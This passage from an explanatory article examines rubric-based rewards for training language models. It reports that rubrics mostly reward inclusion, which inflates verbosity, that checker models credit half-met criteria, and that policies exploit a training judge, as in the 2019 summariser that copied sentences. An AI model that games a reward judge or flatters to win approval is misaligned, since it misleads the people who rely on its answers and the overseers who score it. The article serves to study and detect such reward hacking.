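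On a seven-point scale, the answers had gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. This is probably because 90.2% of the weight in a sample of the rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, and only 8.6% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. Listing the facts an answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could be bloated or misleading. In HealthBench, whose rubrics doctors wrote, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%, so doctors' rubrics may be less lopsided, though they still mostly reward inclusion.

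The model that checks the criteria can introduce further errors. When Mahmoud and colleagues used a weaker checker, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three outside judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger one, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both checkers made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a checker's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, and lists verbosity and sycophancy among the biases. A rubric may therefore stop a tired labeller from choosing the longer text, but the checker may still give that text too much credit.

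Rubrics and comparisons may work best together. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), adding criteria drawn from comparisons during training raised test scores by up to 8 percentage points over human-written rubrics alone. The comparisons evidently contained useful information missing from the rubrics. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) also found that one generic rubric worked worse than rubrics written for each question, so experts probably can't save time by writing a single rubric for everything.

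### Who checks the result?

Several of the evaluations described earlier relied on the same judges who had supplied the training labels. As a simple safeguard, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has both the training judge and a stronger model from another family grade the policy's answers to a separate set of questions every 20 training steps. If the training judge's scores start to exceed the stronger model's, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge.

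The same approach works with people. The labellers in the 2019 study strongly preferred copied summaries to human-written ones, but the researchers, who hadn't supplied those labels, disagreed. They judged the human-written summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message, although OpenAI gives no figures for this. The disagreement showed that the labels did not reflect what the researchers wanted, and more votes from the same labellers would not have revealed the problem.

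New judges can share the old judges' bias. If people generally pick flattering text 60% of the time, a new panel will also approve of a policy that produces flattering text. Developers then need to measure something other than preference, such as how many statements in a summary are false, or whether people in distress contact a doctor after reading a reply.

One such measure is rarely enough. A developer who checked only accuracy would have approved the 2019 policy that copied sentences. Counting the copied sentences would have exposed the problem immediately, but someone first had to decide that copying was a fault.
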